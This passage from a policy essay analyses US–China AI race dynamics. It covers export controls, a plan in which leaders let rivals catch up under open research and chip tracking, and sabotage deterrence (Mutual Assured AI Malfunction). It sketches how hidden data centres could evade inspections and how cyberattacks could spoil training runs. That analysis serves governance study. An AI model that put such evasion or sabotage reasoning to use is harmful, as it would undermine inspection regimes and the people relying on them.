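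Export controls can be consistent with a slowdown for a time, because they slow the follower and give the leader room to slow down too without being overtaken. They are harder to combine with a lasting agreement, because China would have to accept permanent second place in a technology its government might regard as decisive. Offering to relax the controls in exchange for inspections could give China a reason to sign.

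### Letting the others catch up on purpose

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, treats near-equality as an advantage. Under this plan, the leaders deliberately let others catch up, developers share their research openly, and governments track the chips. Fudenberg and Koh add in their summary that the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres could help sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

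The two main measures depend on each other. Open research removes much of the advantage of running ahead, as in Gan's model. But once everyone knows the same methods, how fast each can use them depends largely on computing power, so a country with a secret data centre could pull away from the rest. On Gan's curve, a developer with the same methods but a quarter of the leader's chips would take about 27 months to get through the takeoff period instead of 18. A country that shared its knowledge could therefore still stay ahead by keeping more chips.

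Tracking also has to become more precise as the agreement becomes stricter. Suppose everyone may use 50% of their chips for capability research, and one country secretly uses another 5%. If the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, its research is about 5% faster than the rules allow. If the limit is 5%, the same hidden chips double its research computing power and make its research 41% faster. It would also have everyone else's published findings while keeping its own private. A deep slowdown therefore needs inspectors who can find small data centres as well as giant ones.

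Anyone who shares Amodei's view that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first will dislike this approach, because the United States would give up a lead that it might need if the agreement collapsed. A defender can answer that the lead is worth less than it appears if spies can steal it, if it provokes an attack, or if the leader can't control what it builds. The disagreement is partly about how likely misaligned AI is. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race at 75% should be willing to give up a lot of national advantage for a slower race, while someone who puts it at 5% may think an American lead is the better protection.

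The spread of dangerous knowledge is a harder objection to answer, because it applies even if both governments keep their word. Openly published methods would reach developers outside the agreement, who might need few chips to adapt them for hacking or biological weapons. The participants could share such findings only with one another, but they would then have to trust more companies and officials to keep secrets. A developer could also label its most valuable discoveries as dangerous to avoid sharing them.

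### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Even without an agreement, fear of sabotage might restrain the two countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain a decisive advantage through AI. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, then openly attack power supplies or data centres. Because each state expects this, none has much to gain from seeking such an advantage.

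The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after a first strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the AI version already holds, since large data centres are vulnerable and hard to hide. They recommend that states make clear in advance how they would respond to particular steps, build data centres away from cities, and allow enough inspection to calm others' fears.

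Near-equality could make this arrangement more stable. A country that is level with its rival has less reason to expect sudden defeat, and so less reason to risk a war over one training run. Each side also has valuable projects that the other could damage in retaliation. A country far behind has much less to lose from mutual sabotage, and sabotage might be its only way to stay in the race.

But an attack also achieves more when the two are level. If sabotage sets a project back by six months, a successful attack gives a level country a six-month lead, while a country that was six months behind only catches up. On Gan's curve, a victim that had been level would be at 0.29 on the capability scale when the attacker reached 1, the end of the takeoff period. Each side could see this advantage and fear that the other saw it too.

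The threat of retaliation prevents the attack. If the victim can set the attacker back by six months as well, the two are level again and both have lost half a year. This works as long as the victim knows who attacked it and can still strike back. Neither is certain. A spoiled training run may look like an engineering mistake, and a state that was about to build systems able to defend its data centres might expect to escape retaliation soon. Its rival would then have a reason to attack before then, even if the two were level at the time.

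Both governments also have to agree on their relative strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI capabilities can't be counted like missiles or planes, so two countries can study the same evidence and disagree about who is stronger. An undetected cyberattack may also have disabled part of one side's defences. Both could then enter a crisis expecting to win. Public estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 ranged from about one and a half to nine months, depending on the method, so one government could conclude that the two countries are level while the other concludes that the United States is ahead.

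The same paper warns that AI will leave less time for decisions in a crisis, especially if militaries automate more of their weapons. A weaker state that was losing ground might let a machine decide when to launch nuclear weapons, as the Soviet "dead hand" system could have done in part. But AI might also help keep the peace by monitoring compliance with arms control agreements and making it easier for states to commit to promises. Both sides would have to trust the systems used for this, and a government that suspects its rival of sabotage is unlikely to trust a monitor the rival helped build.
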